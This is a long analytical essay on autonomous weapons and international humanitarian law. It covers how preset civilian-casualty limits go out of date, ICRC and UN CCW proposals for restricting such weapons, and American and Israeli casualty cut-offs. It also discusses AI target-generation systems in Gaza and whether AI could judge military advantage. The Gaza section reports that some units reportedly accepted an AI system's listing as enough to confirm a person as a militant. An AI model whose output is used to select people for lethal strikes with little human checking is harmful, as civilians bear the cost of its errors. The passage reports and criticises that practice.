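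The commander who launched the weapon is responsible for what was foreseeable at 06:00. If the commander knew that the raid might be cancelled and the link might be jammed, and still launched a weapon that would keep applying the old limit, the later change of plan is a weak defence.

After 07:00, if the link works, responsibility shifts towards whoever knows that the raid is off and can contact the weapon, who may be a staff officer rather than the commander. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't say who must cancel or suspend an attack, whereas the duties before an attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon" it. The American directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care. An officer who maintains the limits arguably helps to direct the weapons' use, but the directive doesn't mention that job.

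Blame is harder to assign when no one person knows enough. Suppose an air force general cancels the raid without knowing that an army unit has launched a weapon against the radar. The officer who launched it knows about the limit but hasn't heard about the cancellation. Neither realises that the expected civilian harm has become excessive. A war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute would almost certainly fail, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

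The state would still be responsible under international law for what its forces did. The army could also discipline whoever should have passed on the news, but only if it had given somebody that task. It could name one officer for each limit and keep a log of plan changes, updates and confirmations. Investigators could then tell whether the officer never heard about the cancelled raid, heard and did nothing, or sent an update that the weapon never received.

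## Limits on time, area and targets

Updating a weapon works only if somebody notices that the plan has changed and can still send it an update. An army can reduce its need for updates by using autonomous weapons only where the stored judgement of military advantage will probably still be right at the time of the strike. This means short missions, small areas and few types of target, preferably with no civilians nearby.

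### From activation to restrictions

The legal case for this approach starts from the ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation, when the user must judge every strike that could follow. The ICRC argues that people can do this only if there are few possible outcomes. Armed forces must therefore tightly restrict how long and where the weapon operates, how often it strikes and what it may attack.

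The ICRC cites a 1996 protocol on landmines to support its view that an attack begins when an autonomous weapon is activated. The protocol applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Soldiers can't check who is about to step on a mine, so they have to consider the danger when they lay it.

The number of outcomes matters mainly because more outcomes mean more work for the staff who judge them. Suppose a weapon may strike three types of vehicle near any of ten villages over nine hours. Staff who considered each type of vehicle near each village in each hour would have 270 situations to judge. With one type of vehicle, two villages and one hour, they would have two.

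Some lawyers hold instead that the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target. Their view would still require something like the restrictions, because nobody makes a fresh judgement at that moment. The attack relies on what people decided earlier, and that decision must still be right when the weapon selects the target.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would:

- allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature;
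- limit the duration and area of their operation;
- limit the number of strikes;
- confine them to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- require human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible.

Where supervision isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself. The treaty would also ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC doesn't propose a particular number of hours or square kilometres.

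States have accepted comparable restrictions before. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The 1996 protocol on landmines required fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active, but most states decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those in 1997.

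### What each restriction does

A time limit leaves less time for plans to change after launch. If the weapon launched at 06:00 in the radar example could have searched for only 45 minutes, it would have stopped before the commander cancelled the raid at 07:00. To have a chance of finding the radar at 07:30, the staff would have had to launch at about 07:00, when they could have learned that the raid was cancelled.

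The period that matters starts when people make the judgement, which may be long before launch. If a staff sets a civilian-harm limit on Monday and launches a weapon with it on Wednesday, the limit is two days old even if the flight takes twenty minutes. A short mission is a safeguard only if somebody reviews the limit just before launch.

A small area contains fewer kinds of buildings, roads and vehicles, so the staff can study it properly. They can also find out when people go to market or drive to work. If the area lies within one unit's sector, the officer who launches the weapon is more likely to know what that unit plans to do. But a decision at a distant headquarters can still change a target's military value.

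Limiting the number of strikes reduces the harm done if the judgement is wrong, though it doesn't make the judgement more likely to be right. A weapon allowed ten strikes, with up to two expected civilian deaths in each, could cause twenty expected deaths on the basis of one outdated plan. If it were allowed only one strike, it could cause at most two expected deaths. An army could get round this limit by launching ten weapons that strike once each, so the limit needs to apply to the total number of strikes in the operation.

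Military objectives by nature keep their legal status longer than other targets and are easier to recognise. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine, whose sonar signature differs from a merchant ship's, with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon searching for the trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying civilians away from the fighting. Restricting the types of target therefore helps the weapon avoid civilian objects, but it does little to keep the civilian-harm limit up to date.

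### Where there are no civilians

The last restriction on the ICRC's list, confining the weapon to places without civilians, does the most to solve the problem of changing military advantage. If the attacker expects no civilian harm, they have nothing to weigh against the advantage, so it no longer matters whether destroying the radar would justify two civilian deaths or none.

Sassòli exempts such cases from his objection. Zając makes the same idea the first of his three solutions to the proportionality problem, along with limits for identified targets and price tags. Armed forces already do this with many autonomous weapons, and sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out.

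The attacker still has to be sure that the target is lawful. The absence of people also does not rule out harm to civilians, because an evacuated village still has houses and perhaps a pumping station that supplies the next town. The ICRC would count any reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however distant or delayed.

The judgement that no civilians are present can go out of date. Farmers come back to feed their animals, and fishing boats drift into a naval exclusion zone. An evacuation order doesn't guarantee that everyone has left, and civilians who stay keep their legal protection. But unlike a change of plan, this change happens near the target, where a surveillance drone, for example, could spot a family returning to its farm.

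As a second safeguard, the weapon could store a civilian-harm limit close to zero. This limit would rarely block an attack in open desert or far out at sea.

### How long a judgement lasts

Where civilians may be present, the staff need some idea of how quickly the basis for a civilian-harm limit is likely to fail. As an illustration, suppose it fails at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour, roughly twice the rate in the earlier examples. The chance that it still holds after *T* hours is then:

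*P(T) = e^(−0.1T)*

This comes to about 90 per cent after one hour, 55 per cent after six and 41 per cent after nine. The table applies it to the published endurance of several loitering munitions, assuming the staff set the limit at launch. The American company AeroVironment makes the two Switchblades, and Israel Aerospace Industries makes the others.

| Weapon | Published endurance | Chance that the basis still holds at the end |
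|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | about 20 minutes | 97% |
| Switchblade 600 | about 40 minutes | 94% |
| Mini Harpy | about 2 hours | 82% |
| Harop | 6 to 9 hours, depending on the source | 55% to 41% |
| Harpy | about 9 hours | 41% |

An operator usually picks the target for a Switchblade or a Harop, so neither is an autonomous weapon in normal use. The Harpy homes in on radar signals by itself. The comparison shows how much longer some airframes could search if an army let them select their own targets. Endurance is only the maximum search time, and the staff could set a Harpy to stop searching after an hour.

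Hourly human updates would make a large difference on a long mission. If each review caught every change, the chance that the basis still held would never fall below 90 per cent and would average 95 per cent. Without updates, it would average 66 per cent over a nine-hour mission.

The model is misleading when many weapons depend on the same plan. Suppose an army launches forty weapons for one hour. If each weapon's limit depended on a separate plan, about four limits would be out of date by the end, and it would be extremely unlikely for all forty to be. But if all forty weapons are clearing the way for one offensive, there is a one-in-ten chance that every limit is out of date, and otherwise all are still right. If they are out of date and each limit is two expected civilian deaths, the army could cause up to eighty expected civilian deaths for an offensive that is no longer happening.

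The shared plan also affects the hourly update, because all forty weapons keep the wrong limit if the staff miss the cancellation. If the staff notice it, they can correct all forty with one message. An army that uses one plan for many weapons therefore has a strong reason to assign somebody to watch that plan.

A constant rate is also unrealistic because commanders often make decisions at known times. If a general will decide at 07:00 whether the weather allows a raid, a twenty-minute mission starting at 06:50 is riskier than a two-hour mission starting at 07:05. The staff could make the limit much more reliable by scheduling launches after such decisions, without shortening the missions.

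### Boothby's condition

The lawyer William Boothby would let planners judge the attack in advance if their judgement will stay valid for the whole mission. This test is more flexible than a list of restrictions. It would allow a long patrol against warships in an otherwise empty ocean, but forbid a short flight over a town where the fighting is changing quickly.

The difficulty is deciding how sure planners must be that the basis will hold until the mission ends. At the invented failure rate of 0.1 an hour, a mission could last about an hour for 90 per cent certainty, 31 minutes for 95 per cent and six minutes for 99 per cent. If the basis failed at a tenth of that rate, as it might for tanks in a static war of attrition, 95 per cent certainty would allow about five hours.

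No single time limit would therefore suit every target. Planners would have to estimate how quickly each judgement is likely to fail, and armies don't seem to publish any data on this. Armies could collect some fairly easily by recording when they set each limit and when they would have wanted to change it. Until they do, calling a judgement "valid for the whole mission" depends mostly on the planners' confidence, and planners who want to launch may be too confident.

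### The military cost

The Harpy is useful partly because it can wait. A radar crew who know that one is overhead may keep their radar switched off for hours, which protects friendly aircraft almost as well as destroying the radar would. If the crew learn that the weapon stops searching after thirty minutes, they can keep the radar off until then. Covering nine hours with thirty-minute missions would take eighteen launches.

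The other restrictions have similar drawbacks. A tank can drive out of a small search area in minutes. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature rules out requisitioned trucks, hotels full of troops and most bridges, which may matter more to an offensive than a few more tanks. Excluding places with civilians rules out most towns.

The army could still attack all of these targets with weapons that people control. The limits therefore hinder it most where jamming or the speed of the fighting makes human control difficult.

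The ICRC points out that its proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature matches current practice, which suggests that armies would give up little at present. But armies are moving towards wider use, evidently because they expect to gain from it, and they would lose that future gain under the restrictions. The restrictions would also reduce the number of civilians killed because of judgements that nobody could keep up to date.

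### Whether existing law is enough

Some governments doubt that new binding rules are needed. At the November 2026 review conference, according to Jurist, Russia argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

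A reasonable argument for this position is that the proportionality rule already forbids excessive civilian harm, however long the weapon has been flying. A one-hour treaty limit on flights would forbid some harmless patrols at sea and permit some reckless flights over towns.

This is a good objection to a universal number, which the ICRC isn't asking for. The ICRC also agrees with part of the argument, since it derives most of its restrictions from existing law and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already impose many of them. It argues for a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules require, and because those rules leave some questions open. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference similarly maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

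The ICRC has the stronger argument on how long a judgement of military advantage lasts, because existing law has no agreed answer and relying on it leaves each army to choose its own. The United States already accepts limits on time and area for its own forces under Directive 3000.09, so it disagrees with the ICRC largely over whether a treaty should make such limits binding.

### The UN expert group's text

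The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has discussed these restrictions for years. In its 2023 report, the group said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), goes into more detail. The version of 18 December 2025 contains these provisions:

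| Subject | What the December 2025 draft says states should do |
|---|---|
| Duration | Limit or otherwise restrict it |
| Area | Restrict the geographical scope and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |
| Targets | Restrict the types of targets, and use the weapon only against "military objects" |
| Number of strikes | Restrict how many the weapon can make autonomously |
| Human judgement | Ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations |
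| Stopping the weapon | Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism, or both |

The draft has no figures for time, area or number of strikes. It also doesn't mention military advantage or say how long an assessment stays valid. A commander could follow all of it and still launch a weapon whose civilian-harm limit went out of date an hour later.

Under another provision, a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If a civilian-harm limit counts as a mission parameter, this would stop a weapon from learning a new limit. It would probably still allow adjustments that people wrote beforehand.

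The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to restore it. The ICRC also wanted the group to keep a ban on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, along with specific measures for human judgement and control. Despite the omissions, it considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

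The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says 128 countries agreed. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript.

The Washington Post later reported, relying on anonymous sources, that the United States and Russia had weakened the text. According to IANS's summary of that report, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the changes removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that diplomats from the two countries deleted wording on "predictable and reliable" operation during the last 15 hours of the talks.

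Both deletions matter when limits are out of date. A person reviewing a target might notice that the raid it depended on had been cancelled. A user who can't predict what a weapon will do can't judge its possible strikes in advance, however short the mission. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch found that the report understated the progress made, but still considered it sufficient to start negotiations.

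### The November review conference

The review conference did not start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the final night. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

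The expert group can still propose limits on duration, area and targets over the next two years, but its mandate doesn't require it to, and any one state can block them.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Jurist cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that favour a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

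Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty. If they stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too, their own military rules would determine how long their weapons could search, over what area and for which targets.

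## Preset civilian casualty limits in recent wars

American and Israeli forces have both set numerical limits on civilian casualties in advance. People, not autonomous weapons, applied these limits, and officers still approved the strikes. But the two cases are probably the best available evidence of how armies choose such numbers in wartime and why they change them.

### What the American number triggered

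The American limit was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines as a casualty threshold. If a strike was expected to exceed it, the command running the war had to send the target to the defence secretary or the president for review, unless the rules of engagement delegated that decision. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to cause twelve casualties could still go ahead if someone more senior approved it.

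A strike with eight expected casualties could still be unlawful when the cut-off was ten. The instruction lists five questions to answer before any attack, and the last covers both whether the attack would satisfy the proportionality rule and whether a higher commander has to decide. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise describe the casualty estimate as a policy tool for choosing the level of command, and say that whoever has the authority must still judge proportionality.

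Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian casualties. A local commander can decide whether to strike a supply truck when three casualties are expected, but should refuse if the truck hardly matters. A strike on a headquarters directing an offensive may be lawful with fifteen expected casualties, but the local commander has to ask for approval.

Military staff had no clear-cut method for choosing a civilian casualty limit and often relied on subjective assessments, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. They weighed their objectives against the possible backlash from killing civilians, then set tiers of approval.

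Before staff compared the expected harm with the cut-off, the procedure required them to ask whether a different weapon or method would spare civilians and still accomplish the mission. If not, they estimated casualties separately for day, night and special events such as a market. If only the night estimate exceeded the cut-off, they marked the target "Day attack only".

The American number included the injured as well as the dead, but not people walking or driving past whose presence nobody could predict. The instruction warns staff never to present the estimate as a precise "casualty count". It also notes that misidentified targets caused most incidents of collateral damage. A cut-off can't prevent those incidents, because the staff don't realise they are aiming at civilians.

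### A number meant to settle arguments

Defense Daily, a trade publication, traces the American limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar with four other people. A military lawyer in Florida said that the four might be civilians and that the general in charge could not shoot. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans lost track of him.

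A few months later, Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, held a conference to agree on civilian casualty limits in advance. By Gersten's account, the purpose was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. If the limit was six and four people were near the target, the general could go ahead.

This is one officer's recollection, and he clearly disliked the lawyers' involvement. But if he is right, the number began as a way to make strikes easier to approve. Gersten came to think it couldn't account for the confusion and speed of war.

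### Iraq, Afghanistan and Islamic State

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30 civilian deaths per strike. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein* quotes an interview with Marc Garlasco, a former defence intelligence analyst who worked on targeting for that war. He said that a strike on Saddam Hussein killing up to 29 people was "not a problem". At 30, planners had to ask the president or the defence secretary for permission. The journalist Andrew Cockburn reported that officials almost always gave it.

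A sharp line between 29 and 30 expected civilian deaths makes sense for deciding who approves a strike, since the line has to be somewhere. A limit coded into an autonomous weapon would have to separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones. A sharp line makes less sense for that purpose, because one more expected death hardly changes whether killing a head of government is proportionate.

In Afghanistan the cut-off was zero by 2017, according to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2017), because civilian deaths in American air strikes had become a liability in relations with the Afghan government. The reasoning was different in Iraq and Syria, where the Pentagon saw Islamic State as a greater threat. According to the piece, the number varied between regions "for political reasons".

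The Afghan case suggests that military advantage can't be inferred from a casualty limit alone. Killing a Taliban commander might have been worth as much as before, but civilian deaths were now doing more damage to the American war effort. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) similarly notes that killing civilians is considered self-defeating when protecting them is a priority. Staff who later want to revise a low cut-off therefore need to know whether it was set because the targets mattered little or because civilian deaths would do the attacker too much political harm.

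The cut-off also changed during the campaign against Islamic State, though accounts of the timing differ. Defense Daily reports that it was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2016), citing USA Today, says the rules loosened in autumn 2015, after which Sean MacFarland, the general running the campaign, could order strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without Central Command's approval. Both accounts could be right if the cut-off stayed at zero for most targets while MacFarland could approve more expected deaths for some.

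Within a campaign, the cut-off also depended on the target's rank. Gersten says it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. This is the clearest sign that the cut-offs partly reflected military advantage, although rank is only a rough measure of it.

### Ceiling or allowance

Gersten later became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. When he expected a strike to exceed the cut-off, he sometimes woke the head of Central Command, Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15. He says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best, which suggests that the cut-off hardly limited strikes.

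But a rule that never leads to a refusal can still prevent strikes, because an officer who needs a general's approval will probably ask for it only when the target seems worth the trouble. Nobody keeps a record of the strikes that officers decide not to propose. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs were better for civilians, but the article doesn't give that evidence. A fair comparison would be difficult, because armies may choose lower cut-offs where the fighting is less intense.

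Garlasco's remark about 29 deaths suggests the opposite danger, that planners stop worrying about any death toll below the limit. The written procedure didn't allow this, since the commander still had to judge proportionality. Some commanders probably took that judgement more seriously than others.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that the zero cut-off was much stricter than the law requires, and that it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is right about the law, but it is much harder to say whether a higher cut-off would have shortened the war enough to save more civilians than the additional strikes would have killed.

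Some journalists and human rights groups have called the cut-off value itself a war crime. Graham (2018) rejects this in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* because a conviction under the Rome Statute requires proof of a particular state of mind. A cut-off used to decide who must approve a strike does not show what any particular commander knew about the harm the strike would cause.

### Why the Pentagon dropped it

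The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". In 2021 officials were preparing a new policy on civilian harm, and it was unclear whether they would bring the values back or adopt a non-numerical alternative.

Garlasco thought the numbers had served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against the actual deaths. He said American forces had stopped investigating strikes on the ground in 2015. His own team had relied on old census figures in 2003, so its estimates were biased from the start. The Pentagon said it was generally impractical to compile statistics on how well a particular estimating tool worked, since civilian casualties have so many causes. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said the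 statistics were needed because predicted and actual harm differed.

Others regretted losing the number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without a number or something like it, nothing forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Woods thought that air forces in particular needed such a check, because they are so far removed from the people they bomb. Both arguments favor a number as a way to get people to discuss casualties. If the number were stored in a weapon, the staff would have that discussion when they set it, but not before each strike.

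A preset casualty limit can fail when the estimate is wrong, as it would have in Mosul in March 2017. American aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. No limit, whether ten or thirty deaths, would have stopped the strike, because he did not expect anything like that toll. Even a well-chosen limit would not stop an autonomous weapon from making the same mistake if its estimate were far too low.

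### The Israeli limits in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the Israeli military changed its rules within hours. The investigation draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. It describes four levels of permitted risk to civilians: no deaths, up to five, up to ten, and up to 20. The highest level became the standard at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack.

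| Date | What mid-ranking officers could approve |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike |
| 8 October | Up to 20 in each strike, with no more than 500 civilians endangered per day in total |
| 10 October | Up to 20 in each strike, with no daily total |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
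| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes above 10, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Like the American cut-off, these numbers determined who could approve a strike. Officers were still supposed to judge whether the civilian harm was proportionate, usually with a military lawyer available to advise them. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, could approve strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians if the target was one of a handful of Hamas leaders.

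An earlier investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gave similar figures. Two of its sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member. On several occasions, they said, it allowed more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. They said that before the war it had allowed none when killing low-ranking militants.

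The figures for earlier wars are less consistent. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told a reporter for an NZ Herald article that the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant, which is lower than some of the limits Kingsley describes. The sources agree that the limits rose sharply in October 2023, even for the lowest-ranking fighters.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented and hardly comparable to others, citing the scale of the attack, fighters hiding among civilians, and Hamas's tunnels. It said such factors affect how the law applies, including to the choice of targets and to judgments about which precautions are feasible.

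### AI-assisted target lists

A higher limit allows more civilian harm in each strike, but total harm also depends on the number of targets. In earlier wars, Israeli officers worked from a database of hundreds of carefully vetted people and places. This time the air force used up much of the database within days. Commanders pressed intelligence officers for new targets, and five officers told the Times that many officers were encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

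To keep up, officers used software that combined phone calls, satellite images and phone locations to find militants. One system, the Gospel, cross-referenced these sources automatically. Kingsley describes another, Lavender, as a database of suspected militants. The +972 investigation describes it as an AI system that marked people as suspects, as many as 37,000 according to a summary in Dawn.

Neither system launched weapons. But three officers told the Times that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm somebody as a militant. Other units required more, such as hearing the person talk about their role in Hamas's military wing. The Israeli military denied that its policy was to rely on Lavender alone. It said that officers always verified the systems' output, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who didn't.

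The combination of a long target list and a limit for each strike matters most for coded rules. If the army attacked all 37,000 people separately and each strike reached a limit of 15 civilians, the expected toll would be 555,000 civilians. Nobody suggests that the army planned this, and most strikes presumably had much lower estimates. But a limit for each strike does little to restrain the total once software can produce targets by the thousand.

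The daily limit of 500 expected civilian deaths provided the missing cap across strikes. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day at 20 expected deaths each, or 100 strikes at five. Officials told the Times that it was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Schmitt, whose proposal for coded limits appears earlier, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might instead take it for a quota they had to reach. The army dropped the limit after two days, so there is little evidence of whether officers treated it as a cap or a quota.

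*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Speed affects accuracy because officers who have to approve more targets in a day have less time to check each one.

### Estimates that were already out of date

The limit of 20 could constrain strikes only if officers estimated civilian deaths accurately. In the most careful cases, they hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby. More often they used a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated from phone activity how many residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the surrounding area.

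On 16 November 2023 a strike on the edge of Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Most people had left the neighbourhood, so the model's estimate would have been only a few civilians in the house. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 died.

Hours could also pass between the estimate and the strike. In one attempt to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, officers last checked who was with him seven hours before the strike. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women. With the target gone, the attack offered no military advantage, although the limit and the estimate had not changed. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that judgements will go out of date between activation and strike, but evidently this can also happen when people approve every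 attack.

### What moved the Israeli numbers

The increase in October 2023 had at least some connection to military advantage, since stopping an enemy fighter is worth more when the enemy is attacking. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat, and the leadership also feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon.

This doesn't explain why the new standard should set the same number for rocket factories and small ammunition stores, or for senior commanders and the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families. Some of these targets must have mattered much more than others. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reports that the army routinely used unguided bombs on junior operatives because they were low-value targets. If so, the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths to kill people it did not consider worth a guided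 bomb, which is hard to reconcile with a limit based on military advantage.

Kingsley reports that the military tightened the rules in November amid a global outcry and while trying to conserve ammunition. Public pressure may therefore have mattered as much as any fall in the value of the targets. But the new rule distinguished low-ranking fighters who threatened Israeli infantry from those who didn't, the sort of distinction that a limit based on military advantage should make.

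Some evidence suggests that officers treated the new limit as an allowance. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period elsewhere. These are counts of actual deaths, possibly including fighters, so they don't show how many civilian deaths officers expected. According to the Times, some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, but five senior officers described the prevailing mood with a Hebrew slang phrase for attacking without restraint.

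### When the weapon stores the number

These cases weaken the objection that nobody can put a number on acceptable civilian harm in advance, since two armies have done it, but they don't show that the numbers were right. They concern strikes on people as well as buildings, whereas Zając would use price tags only for military equipment.

The main difference with a coded limit is what happens after the comparison:

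| Expected civilian harm | People applying an approval threshold | A weapon with a stored limit |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the number | An officer still has to judge whether the strike is proportionate | The weapon strikes |
| Above the number | The officer can ask a superior | The weapon holds fire |

Raising an approval threshold allows officers to approve strikes that are expected to kill more civilians, but doesn't require them to. Suppose an army raises its limit from 10 expected civilian deaths per strike to 20, and there are 60 targets with 15 expected deaths each. If officers decide that a third of the targets don't justify the deaths, they make 40 strikes, with 600 expected deaths. Autonomous weapons with the new limit would strike all 60, with 900 expected deaths. The two totals would be much closer if officers approved targets in a hurry instead of considering each strike.

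When expected civilian casualties exceed the limit, a limit stored in the weapon is stricter than one a commander can waive. Austin could grant every request for a cut-off of 15, but a weapon with a fixed limit of zero would hold fire because nobody could approve an exception. This would protect civilians from commanders who approve exceptions too easily, unless those commanders launched the next weapon with a higher limit.

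Changing the limits as quickly as in Gaza would also be a problem with autonomous weapons. Weapons out of contact would keep the old limit, and weapons in depots could keep it for weeks if nobody reset them. An army would need to tell its officers about the new rule and also know which limit each weapon holds.

People can also notice when a model is consistently wrong. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that their model's estimates were badly inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones. According to internal assessments, the analysts' warnings led to little or no action for at least several weeks. A weapon using the same model would give no such warnings, so the army would have to find the errors by comparing estimates with actual deaths. Eleven Israeli officers told the Times that the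 military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews.

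## Whether AI could judge military advantage itself

Human updates and tight restrictions both leave the weapon using a number that people chose earlier. The third remedy is to have an AI system assess the military advantage just before each strike. The system would have to reason about war roughly as well as a competent officer and know the commander's current plan. Even if it could do both, the law might still require a person to decide.

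### Early doubts about machine judgement

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that autonomous weapons "would inherently lack human qualities" that restrain the killing of civilians. Human Rights Watch (2016) later argued more specifically that people can make sense of unforeseen behaviour because they can identify with other human beings, while machines "must be programmed in advance". The group thought this would make it hard for a machine to tell civilians from fighters, and even harder to apply the proportionality rule.

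Schmitt and Thurnher answered that the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect. They also called a ban premature, because it would rest on guesses about weapons that nobody had built yet and might rule out some that would harm fewer civilians. Zając, writing in 2023, assumed that only human-level AI could judge military advantage, so he left that judgement to people and gave the weapon fixed values for it.

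AI has changed a great deal since then. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can respond to situations that no programmer listed. Given a description of a tank chained to a recovery truck, a current model can work out that the tank won't fight today, a case that the hand-written adjustments discussed earlier couldn't handle. Zając's "human-level" has also become hard to apply as a test, because models now beat experts at some tasks and still make elementary mistakes at others. Finding out whether they can judge military advantage requires testing them and comparing the results with how well people do it.

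### How far human experts agree

If the standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, it matters whether reasonable people make similar decisions. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this on 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Each participant read about two possible attacks in an invented war, in which Country B has invaded Country A without justification. In the first, A's army has a chance to hit B's general headquarters. Destroying it would considerably weaken B's ability to run the war, but it is near a densely populated area, and the chance will probably be gone tomorrow. In the second, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses.

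Participants who thought the target was lawful could allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it at almost any cost, or name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also decline to answer. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, give the answers of those who named a number:

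| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The academics and officers understood the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. But they disagreed on how many. For the headquarters, a quarter of the academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, while another quarter would accept 500 or more.

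Nationality explained some of the spread in answers, since the Americans named higher numbers and disagreed more among themselves. The academics' answers also depended partly on which of the two cases they read first. Neither academic discipline nor combat experience explained the spread.

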